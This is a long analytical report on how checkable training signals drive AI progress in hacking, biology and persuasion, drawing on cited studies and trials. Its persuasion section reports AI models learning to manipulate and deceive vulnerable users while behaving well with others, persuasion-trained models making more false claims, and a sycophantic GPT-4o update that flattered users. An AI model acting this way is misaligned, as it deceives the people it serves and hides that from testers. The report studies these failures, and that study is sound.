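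Proofs at this scale can be hard to check. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and the mathematician Anthropic asked to look at it ran out of memory trying to compile it. The company then lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Formal statements can also become too long to inspect easily. Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills many thousands of pages. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reports meeting nobody who claimed to have read the hardest of them with care. The best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its system proved it.

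In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and other experts in formal proof (2026) write that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally. But they worry about the rush to translate all of mathematics into Lean, because a bad job could do lasting damage. Lean cannot check whether a library's definitions are well chosen, which is a matter of taste and foresight.

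### Hacking skill without hacking lessons

On 23 October the Chinese company Moonshot released the model Kimi K3.1 Pro, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

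The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still kept 48 of the 57.5 points that the unfiltered new Kimi had gained over the old one. The most likely explanation is that finding a flaw in a program draws mostly on the same abilities as writing and repairing one, such as following what the code does, running it, reading the error and trying again. If so, a developer who trains a model heavily on checkable programming tasks would get much of the hacking skill without aiming for it.

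The results have other possible explanations. Filters miss some material, and ordinary programming text contains a lot about security, including public descriptions of old flaws and their repairs. The new model is probably better than its predecessor at almost everything, so a test of any skill might have shown a large jump. The removed material may also matter more for whole operations than for self-contained puzzles that can be scored automatically. Separating these explanations would require two models that differ only in how much programming practice they had, but Moonshot's comparison changes the attack material and keeps the programming roughly constant.

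Still, the result is evidence against the idea that developers could leave out the dangerous skills and keep the useful ones. It also makes the argument about training signals slightly less direct, because exploit-finding has an excellent verifier of its own but may be advancing mainly because ordinary programming has one.

Skill of this kind also spreads quickly. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best models with downloadable parameters trail the best closed ones by six to seven months. Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and anyone who downloads them can train the model further on whatever they like.

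### The same checks on the defender's side

Any verifier for finding flaws can also check fixes. If an input crashes a program, a repair succeeds when the input no longer crashes it and the program still passes its ordinary tests. A developer can therefore run the same training loop on repairs, just as fast and at about the same cost, so the training signal does not favour attackers.

A repair is harder to verify than a flaw, however. One crash proves that a flaw exists, but a repair that works on one input may fail on the next. More tests help, but no finite number of them covers every input, and an attacker needs only one way in that the defenders missed.

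A formal proof can cover every input at once. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports on a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after first repairing bugs it found. One result, for a library for RISC-V computer chips, establishes that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Work of this kind used to be very slow. The proofs for seL4, the core of one operating system, took 20 person-years.

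The RISC-V result covers only memory errors in single-threaded programs whose inputs have a maximum size. Such proofs don't rule out attacks that use a stolen password or abuse a feature that works as its designers intended. Somebody also has to decide which properties are worth proving, and a badly chosen security property has the same defect as the faulty version of Fermat's theorem.

Within those limits, machine-checked proof could change the balance between attack and defence more than better bug-hunting would, because it removes a whole class of flaws instead of finding them one at a time. Whether it does so in time depends partly on how quickly organisations such as hospitals and power companies install repaired software, which no verifier speeds up. Some of that software runs on equipment that nobody has updated in years. An attack works as soon as it exists, so machines remain exposed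 until the repair is installed. For software, the danger therefore depends less on the order in which the skills arrive than on how long the defences take to reach the machines that need them.

### How much of the gain comes from the check

All this is consistent with the claim that checkable rewards drive progress, but it is weak evidence, since commercial demand for coding tools could produce the same pattern. A set of experiments in which models improved even though the rewards carried no information is a bigger problem for the claim.

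In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with several kinds of reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters that was pretrained on a lot of mathematics. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of a standard set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
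| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required format, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Rewards given by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct marking, but Rad and colleagues' model learned almost nothing from a checker no better than chance. The difference is partly due to the models. When Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on models from the Llama and OLMo families, meaningless rewards mostly failed to help or did harm, while correct rewards helped the OLMo models considerably.

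The researchers traced some of the effect to the model's habit of writing out its reasoning as Python code, although it had no means of running the code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the rest 28.0% of the time. After training, even with meaningless rewards, it used code in more than 90% of answers. This change can't explain the whole gain. If every answer had used code, and code answers had stayed as accurate as before, the score would have risen to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points out of the 21.4.

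Researchers disagree about the rest. Shao and colleagues point to the clipping in GRPO's formula, which can strengthen a model's existing habits even when the rewards are random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) holds that random rewards mostly change how widely a model spreads its guesses, and that this can't replace a genuine signal. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu are more skeptical, and argue that some of these gains should first have to beat what the untrained model achieves with just a better prompt. Shao and colleagues themselves found that this model's scores were very sensitive to the prompt's wording.

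*Spurious Rewards* also contains a hint that the model had seen some of the test problems before. On a competition held after the training data ended, correct rewards clearly did best, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this possibility with newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. With these problems, correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model, random rewards gave unstable results, and rewarding wrong answers made its performance collapse.

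Leaked problems don't explain every gain from random rewards, though. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also found gains on freshly generated problems, but only in some versions of a model. They took two snapshots of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on more carefully chosen text. They then trained both snapshots on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times. When the later snapshot had written the answers, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. They conclude that the later snapshot already had abilities it could not yet use reliably, and that almost any training in the right area helped bring them out.

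Average gains can conceal large differences between runs. In another set of runs, the later snapshot gained only 4.5 points on average, but the best of the 16 runs went from 13.5% to 80%. A developer needs problems with known answers to tell which run to keep, so the check that was missing from training is still needed at the end.

These experiments weaken the first premise of the argument but don't overturn it. They suggest that some of the improvement small models show under checkable rewards comes from ability they had already gained in pretraining. If that holds beyond mathematics, a skill that people have written about at length might improve with a poorer training signal than its score on the scale suggests. Forecasting and negotiation might be such skills, but none of these studies tested them. Leaked answers explain much less at the frontier, because no training text contained a proof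 of the Riemann hypothesis.

In October 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord raised a separate doubt, arguing that reinforcement learning had helped mainly by teaching models to use more thinking time well. Ord based this on charts OpenAI published for its first reasoning models. Letting a model think 100 times longer raised its score on a hard mathematics competition from about 20% to about 80%. Using 100 times more computing for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much computing for training.

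Developers could afford this at first because reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of training costs. Suppose it costs 1% as much as pretraining. Multiplying it by ten then raises the total from only 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining, a 5.5-fold increase. Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point and that cheap gains from scaling reinforcement learning were nearly over.

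The slowdown this seems to imply did not appear in the following year. The mathematics results came later, and METR was still describing rapid improvement in AI research skills in November 2026. Ord's estimates hold the method fixed while computing grows, so better training problems, better verifiers and more efficient algorithms could all have made up the difference. The argument about thinking time has held up better. A model that can run a test or call Lean halfway through a long attempt can find its mistakes and make use of the extra hours. A model drafting a negotiating strategy gets no such correction, so longer thought may only elaborate an early error. Longer reasoning would then widen the lead of checkable skills even if further training brought no gains. The strongest hacking ability would also be expensive to run at first, so governments and large companies could afford it before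 anyone else.

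## Biology: what it costs when the check is a laboratory experiment

Unlike code, a biological experiment proposed by a model can't be checked until someone carries it out. Two of the six dangerous skills on Karnofsky's list concern chemical and biological weapons, so if slow checks hold AI back in any area that matters, they should do so in biology.

### Design, build, test, analyse

Biologists usually settle a question by repeating a cycle of four steps. To find which mixture of ingredients makes a protein most cheaply, for example, they choose some recipes, prepare the DNA and other ingredients and mix them, measure how much protein each mixture makes, and work out what to try next. Smith, Wong and colleagues did this in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* with a protein that glows, so a machine could read the amount from the brightness. Their reactions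 generally ran for 20 hours, which is quick for biology, since experiments on living cells often take weeks and experiments on animals take months.

A test can also give the wrong result for reasons unrelated to the recipe. Smith and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, made four copies of every mixture. In some early batches, the standard deviation across copies was over 40% of their average. The robots were dispensing some liquids unevenly, and some ingredients were coming out of solution. After staff reformulated the ingredients, the typical figure fell to 17%.

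Suppose one recipe really makes 20% more protein than another. If the errors follow a bell curve, a single test of each recipe would rank them correctly about 63% of the time with 40% variation and 77% of the time with 17%. Averaging four copies of each test at 17% variation raises this to 93%, at four times the cost. Finding the cause of the variation also took experienced people. A beginner who gets no protein can't easily tell whether the recipe, the ingredients or their own technique is at fault.

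On the verifiability scale, an ordinary laboratory test of this kind gets 1 for delay and usually 1 for cost, while a software test gets 3 for both. Some claims get 0, such as a claim about how a disease would spread through a population, because nobody can ethically test it by releasing the disease.

### What 100,000 checks would cost

Ginkgo sells outside customers one of the simplest possible checks, a test of whether its standard mixture makes a given protein. A program can place the order. According to Ginkgo Cloud Lab's *Full API Reference for AI Agents*, the test costs $39 a sample and returns a pass or fail result within ten days.

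Software tests have no list price, so the comparison below assumes that each test takes ten seconds on a processor core rented at 5 cents an hour. It also assumes that training uses the checks in 100 rounds of 1,000, and that all the checks in a round run at once.

| | Software test | Protein test at an automated laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one check | about 0.014 cents | $39 |
| Price of 100,000 checks | about $14 | $3.9 million |
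| Wait for each round | 10 seconds | up to 10 days |
| Wait over 100 rounds | 17 minutes | up to 2.7 years |

The laboratory checks cost about 280,000 times as much, but a leading AI company could easily afford the $3.9 million. The wait of almost three years is a much bigger obstacle, because the company would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

Prices for laboratory tests vary widely. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Structural Biology FY26 Price Sheet* lists an average price of $509 for internal customers to test whether living cells will make a protein. At that price, 100,000 tests would cost $51 million. Facilities that screen chemicals for possible drugs charge far less per test. The OSU Comprehensive Cancer Center's *Cost structure* page gives a typical price of $7,500 to set up a screen and $1 for each well, one of 384 small hollows in a plastic plate. At those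 rates, 100,000 wells would cost $107,500 before any discount for size. CeMM (2025), a research institute in Vienna, charges €44 for a whole plate, including standard ingredients. With €6,400 to develop the test and €769 for a single batch, 100,000 wells would cost about €18,700. Michigan State University charges internal customers about 25 cents a compound for a biochemical screen of 25,000 compounds, but they have to supply the reagents.

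The price of a biological check depends heavily on how much has to be built for it. Screens are cheap largely because they repeat one test on compounds already in stock. A model in training would propose something new each time, and somebody would have to make it before testing it. Ginkgo's recipes avoided most of that expense because the DNA stayed the same within each round and only the mixture changed. The best previously published recipe cost $1,676 a litre, or about 3 cents per tiny reaction, before counting plates, machines and staff.

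### Stand-ins for the experiment

The easiest way to avoid laboratory experiments is to test models on what experts already know. The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and 172 of them require images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the experts' score on the other 107 as 21.1%. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

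The low expert scores partly reflect the format, which asks for every correct answer in a list. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 75% of the time will get all five right only 24% of the time. More seriously, an answer key contains only what its writers knew. A developer could train a model on such questions because marking them costs almost nothing, but the training could not reward a correct idea that the writers hadn't thought of.

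Other tests come closer to actual laboratory work. For *LABBench2* (2026), experts took written laboratory protocols and introduced an error that would unambiguously make the experiment fail. The model has to name the one important error. Real failures are harder to diagnose because they may have several causes, or a cause that isn't in the written protocol, such as a bad batch of an ingredient.

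*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a similarly named test from the company Gamow Labs, uses real records from drug discovery and genomics. The researchers gave AI agents everything a laboratory knew at some decision point, asked for the next step, and marked the answers against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory decided. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge. The test had only 20 tasks. A laboratory's decision also isn't always the best one available, so an agent could lose marks for a better idea.

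Even interpreting results may be harder than older tests suggested. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, because images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work.

A developer can also replace the experiment with a computer model of it. Istrate, Milletari and colleagues did this in *rbio1* because, they write, laboratory experiments "cannot scale with computation". They trained a language model to reason about biology, using a model of how cells behave to judge its answers. They call this soft verification because the judgments are approximate, unlike the definite results of a program that tests code. Their language model achieved the best results to date on PerturbQA, a set of questions about how cells respond to interference with their genes. They present the approach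 as a proof of concept.

The drawback is that the trained model learns the cell model's mistakes along with its correct predictions. These mistakes are the same every time, and Egashira and colleagues found that errors of this kind could derail training. A simulator is most reliable for experiments similar to those used to build it, but a developer would most want help with less similar ones. The *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) test, which uses a simulator and a language-model judge to assess plans for routine DNA work, has a related weakness. Its simulator can't capture every variation in ingredients, handling and growth, and agreement between its graders doesn't establish that a plan would work.

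### Laboratories run by models

The most direct way to deal with slow checks is to speed up the laboratory. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 designed batches of recipes for making a protein, Ginkgo's robots mixed and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. Over six months the laboratory tested 36,000 recipes on 580 plates and produced almost 150,000 measurements. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

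Smith and colleagues describe this as data generation on a scale "sufficient to support reinforcement learning". The number of measurements is close to the 164,000 checks that Rad and colleagues used to train a small model on programming. But most of the measurements were repeats, and GPT-5 designed its recipes in six rounds, while the programming model went through 1,410. GPT-5 read the results between rounds, but nobody used them to adjust its parameters. The experiment shows that a laboratory can produce enough measurements for training, but not that it can return them often enough.

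Smith and colleagues also tested a cheap substitute for laboratory results. In the first three rounds, a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored the designs before the laboratory ran them. The best recipes came from designs with both high and low scores, and costs kept falling in the two rounds without scoring. They consider this inconclusive, but it's a poor sign for training a model on another model's scores for its designs.

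Even a laboratory measurement can mislead if it comes from a miniature version of the real task. The recipe with the lowest cost in small tubes made 3.04 grams of protein per litre there but only 0.29 on the plates. Another made 2.77 in tubes and 0.78 on the plates. Plate results alone would have favored the second recipe, which made less protein in tubes. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that the results cover one protein and one system, and that people still had to handle ingredients and improve the protocols. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new recipes on twelve other proteins, it made six of them in easily visible amounts.

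A smaller project had a faster cycle. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes work with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, in which GPT-5 suggested improvements to a routine technique for copying DNA. Scientists carried out the suggestions in cycles of one or two days, trying 44 variants of the first stage over five rounds. When they retested the best eight, many showed smaller effects. This is expected after picking the highest of many single measurements, because some are high by chance. The best variant that held up improved efficiency 2.6-fold.

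For the second stage, GPT-5 made 13 suggestions in a single round, and the best gave a 36-fold improvement. The two stages together gave 79-fold. Most of the gain therefore came from a suggestion GPT-5 made without any feedback, and the experiments were needed only to identify it. The second stage may just have had more room for improvement, but the result suggests that a model with enough knowledge from text can get useful results from a handful of experiments.

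Robots aren't yet as good as people at this work. A robot that ran one of the improved methods got 89% of the relative improvement that human scientists got, but only about a tenth as many colonies of bacteria. Its results would therefore have ranked the methods correctly, which may be enough for training a model, but someone who needs the product would care more about the tenfold loss.

### What happened when novices had AI help

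A model's high scores on written tests matter most if the model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial enrolled 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

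The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The participants had goals but no instructions. The researchers who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
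|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, the easiest core task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close. Participants with AI also grew cells successfully about six days sooner and got further through nearly every stage of the work. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

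The trial was too small for tasks this hard. The planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With only nine successes, the trial had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its results therefore make a very large effect unlikely but can't distinguish a modest benefit from none.

The same kind of help looks much more powerful on written tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered over 17% of questions correctly, against about 5% for those without it. The largest gain was on a coding task, where the average score was 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without. Novices with AI did no better on long written answers about virology, scoring 0.534 against 0.582 for those without it.

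Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap between written and practical results. Novices may not recognise a bad answer or know what to ask next, and some skills are easier to show than to describe. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, those with AI lost confidence in its usefulness, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

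In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans challenged the idea that poor manual skill explains most of the failures, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Their team, from the nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, reread the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. Part of that task involved only choosing the right materials and method, with no laboratory work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, of whom only 12 succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those, or 41%, succeeded.

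The models had often given incorrect advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41% may be an overestimate, since participants who planned well were probably also more careful in the lab. Still, the reanalysis shows that part of what held the novices back was a checkable skill. A computer can check whether a set of DNA pieces fits together, and training improves skills of that kind quickly.

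### A brake on training and a brake on an attacker

The reassuring view is that AI models should improve much more slowly at weapons-relevant biology than at finding software flaws, because biology depends on physical results, which arrive slowly. The other view is that this limit is already weakening, because models learn a great deal from text, laboratories are getting cheaper to automate, and a government can pay for whatever experiments it needs. Each view is partly right, because slow experiments limit both how fast a model can learn by trial and error and what a person can do with its advice.

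How much slow checks affect training depends on whether the knowledge already exists. Models can learn from decades of published experiments, which is probably why they could outscore virologists on written questions without running any experiments themselves. Slow checks should matter much more for discovering something new, where no text contains the answer.

An attacker doesn't need thousands of checks, because a procedure that works only one time in ten has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts. Lack of skill, materials and time holds back inexperienced attackers, and researchers disagree about how much the skill matters. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that people overrate it. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, while learning to diagnose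 an unfamiliar failure takes years. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

The Active Site trial offers some support to both sides. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the planners had expected to be difficult. Yet only nine of the 153 participants finished the core tasks, even though the laboratory was already stocked with everything they needed. They had only about 156 hours, though, and a determined person could take much longer.

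Each of these two brakes mainly limits a different one of Karnofsky's two weapons skills. Guiding a non-expert relies mostly on existing knowledge, which models can get from text, so the main obstacle is the non-expert's lack of practical laboratory skill. A state programme already has trained scientists and equipped laboratories, but help in making far more damaging weapons would probably require new results, and there slow experiments still limit what a model can learn. The 41% scores on choosing the next experiment suggest that models are not yet very good at this kind of judgement, at least without a hint.

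More funding can shorten the wait only partly. With cycles of one or two days, like those in the Red Queen Bio project, 100 rounds of training would take 100 to 200 days instead of 2.7 years. A well-funded laboratory could manage that, but it would still wait roughly 10,000 times as long as it would for the software tests.

The trial's results are also becoming dated, since participants used models from the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as an estimate of the worst case. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running new trials every six months or so, and identifies a shortage of skilled staff, more than cost, as the main obstacle. It also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed.

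The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold benefit from AI in a repeat of the trial with a rough doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A fivefold benefit would be about twice the upper end of the range in the 2025 trial. If a repeat with 2026 models found even a two- or threefold benefit, that would be strong evidence that inexperience is becoming less of an obstacle.

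Automated laboratories could remove part of that obstacle, because a customer who sends a design to a robot doesn't need manual laboratory skills. But the company that owns the robot can inspect each design and refuse to run it, whereas an attacker can test an exploit on their own computer without anyone else reviewing it first.

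## Persuasion: training on approval and engagement

Persuasion can be tested on an audience within minutes, without a laboratory, though people often class it with negotiation and strategic advice as a matter of judgement that no program can mark. A program can record whether a reader clicks or a listener donates, and a pollster can ask the same question before and after a conversation to measure how far the answer moved. Cheaper professional persuasion is on Karnofsky's list of dangerous skills, so a good training signal here would support the view that AI will develop dangerous skills first.

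### When the verifier is an audience

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paid members of the public about £12 an hour to talk with a persuader by text, typically for 14 minutes, so each conversation cost under £3 in pay. Rad and colleagues used 164,000 checks over 1,410 rounds to train a small programming model. The same number of conversations would cost about £460,000, and the same number of rounds would take two weeks if 116 people were available day and night, instead of the decades that slow laboratory tests would need.

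However, a single person's answer is a noisy signal. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that one openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, there is only about a 60% chance that a person who had that conversation would end up more favourable than a person who hadn't. A check based on one person's answer would therefore get 0 for reliability on the verifiability scale. But these errors are mostly random, so a reward model can average them out over many conversations.

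### Turning opinion change into a reward

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) built such a reward model in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part in three experiments covering 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, talked with a model that tried to persuade them of a set position, and then rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The model's persuasive effect is the difference, in points, between the two groups' average ratings afterwards.

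The researchers turned these ratings into a reward in four steps:

1. They collected 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o, each with a record of how far the person's opinion had moved.
2. They trained another copy of GPT-4o to predict the final change in opinion from the conversation so far. This copy was the reward model.
3. In each new conversation, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies at every turn, or 20 in the last experiment.
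4. The reward model scored the replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

Choosing the best reply does not change the persuading model's parameters. Reinforcement learning would train the model on the same scores. The gain from choosing the best reply depends on how much the replies' scores vary. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 12 replies is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 20 about 1.9, so generating more replies soon adds little.

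| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing in pretraining | 1.6 |
| Reward model, added to models with downloadable parameters | 2.3 |
| Reward model, added to commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations as examples | 0.3 (could be zero) |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the listener | 0.4 |
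| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of an 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An actor with little money could therefore have a competitively persuasive model without help from a large company. Showing a model examples of successful persuasion achieved almost nothing, while choosing replies by their scores worked, which fits the claim that models learn more from scores than from imitation.

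The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and differed in the training OpenAI gave them after pretraining. The resulting gain in persuasiveness was larger than the 3.2 points the researchers predicted from 100 times more computing. OpenAI hasn't said what it changed, so we can't tell whether a persuasion signal produced the gain. The reward model made commercial models only slightly more persuasive, perhaps because their replies were more alike and gave it less to choose from.

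### Why the persuasive models were less accurate

The researchers also used AI to pick out 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and check them by web search. Its accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Models persuaded people more when they made more claims, at a rate of about 0.3 points per extra claim. But the claims also became less reliable:

- Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points in the models with downloadable parameters.
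- When told to argue with facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions.
- In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, the models made about 22 claims per conversation and 30% of them were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16%.

These last figures work out to between six and seven false claims per conversation instead of about one. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive, so the falsehoods themselves don't seem to be what persuades people. A model probably gets more claims wrong when it has to produce many of them quickly, and a reward based only on opinion change doesn't discourage this. A developer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each claim that fails a fact-check,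 but would then have to run the fact-checks.

### Training on sales and votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained the persuading models themselves. They used two models of about 8 billion parameters, one Qwen and one Llama. The models wrote pairs of competing sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from biographies of political candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini with different personal backgrounds, then commented on both messages in a pair and chose one. El and Zou trained the models on the message that the majority preferred. In the variant shown below, the models also learned to predict the simulated people's comments.

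The table's second column shows how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version rose above 50%. The other columns show how often GPT-4o, as judge, found that a message misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| Task and model | Gain in wins (points) | False messages before | False messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
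| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but deception rose in five of the six cases and fell in the sixth. In one example, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Most of the rates are low, so percentage increases exaggerate the changes. The best-known figure from the paper, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is the change from 1.7% to 4.8% in the fifth row. The abstract also pairs the Llama model's 4.9-point gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation that came from the Qwen model.

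Simulated customers might reward things that real ones would not. El and Zou tested this for the Llama model's sales pitches by showing people 925 pairs of descriptions. The participants preferred the trained model's version 56.2% of the time, which is better than chance, so at least some of what the model learned from simulated buyers worked on real people. Simulated audiences also answer in seconds and cost far less than paying people.

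### Training on the user's thumbs-up

Chatbot users already rate answers as they go, so a company doesn't need to recruit an audience. Williams and Carroll (2024) gave an early warning about training on these ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. At that rate, a tester who read 50 conversations with randomly chosen users would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing no vulnerable user.

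OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with real users. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

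OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

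Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' ratings give the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the ratings make up a fifth of the total reward, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.58 to 0.50. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.65 to 0.55. The two answers tie when ratings make up a third. Several small changes to the mixture, each harmless alone, could together cross that threshold.

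OpenAI's tests before the release also relied heavily on approval. The update did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good. Testing the update on more users would not have helped, because their approval was the wrong thing to measure.

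### Against champions and canvassers

By 2026, AI models were better at persuading people by text than the best human persuaders researchers could recruit. In experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations with a human or an AI, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid research time. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. Canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, moved opinions by 6.9 points, and AI models moved them by about 13.

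The AI models' advantage came mostly from volume. They averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Eight hours of that practice had improved the debaters' results by only one point, which could have been chance.

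The AI also raised more money than the canvassers. Participants who had talked with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. A ten-minute conversation with a canvasser paid £140 an hour costs about £23 in wages, so the AI fits Karnofsky's description of cheaper professional persuasion well, at least once someone has agreed to talk.

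In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading AI models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.

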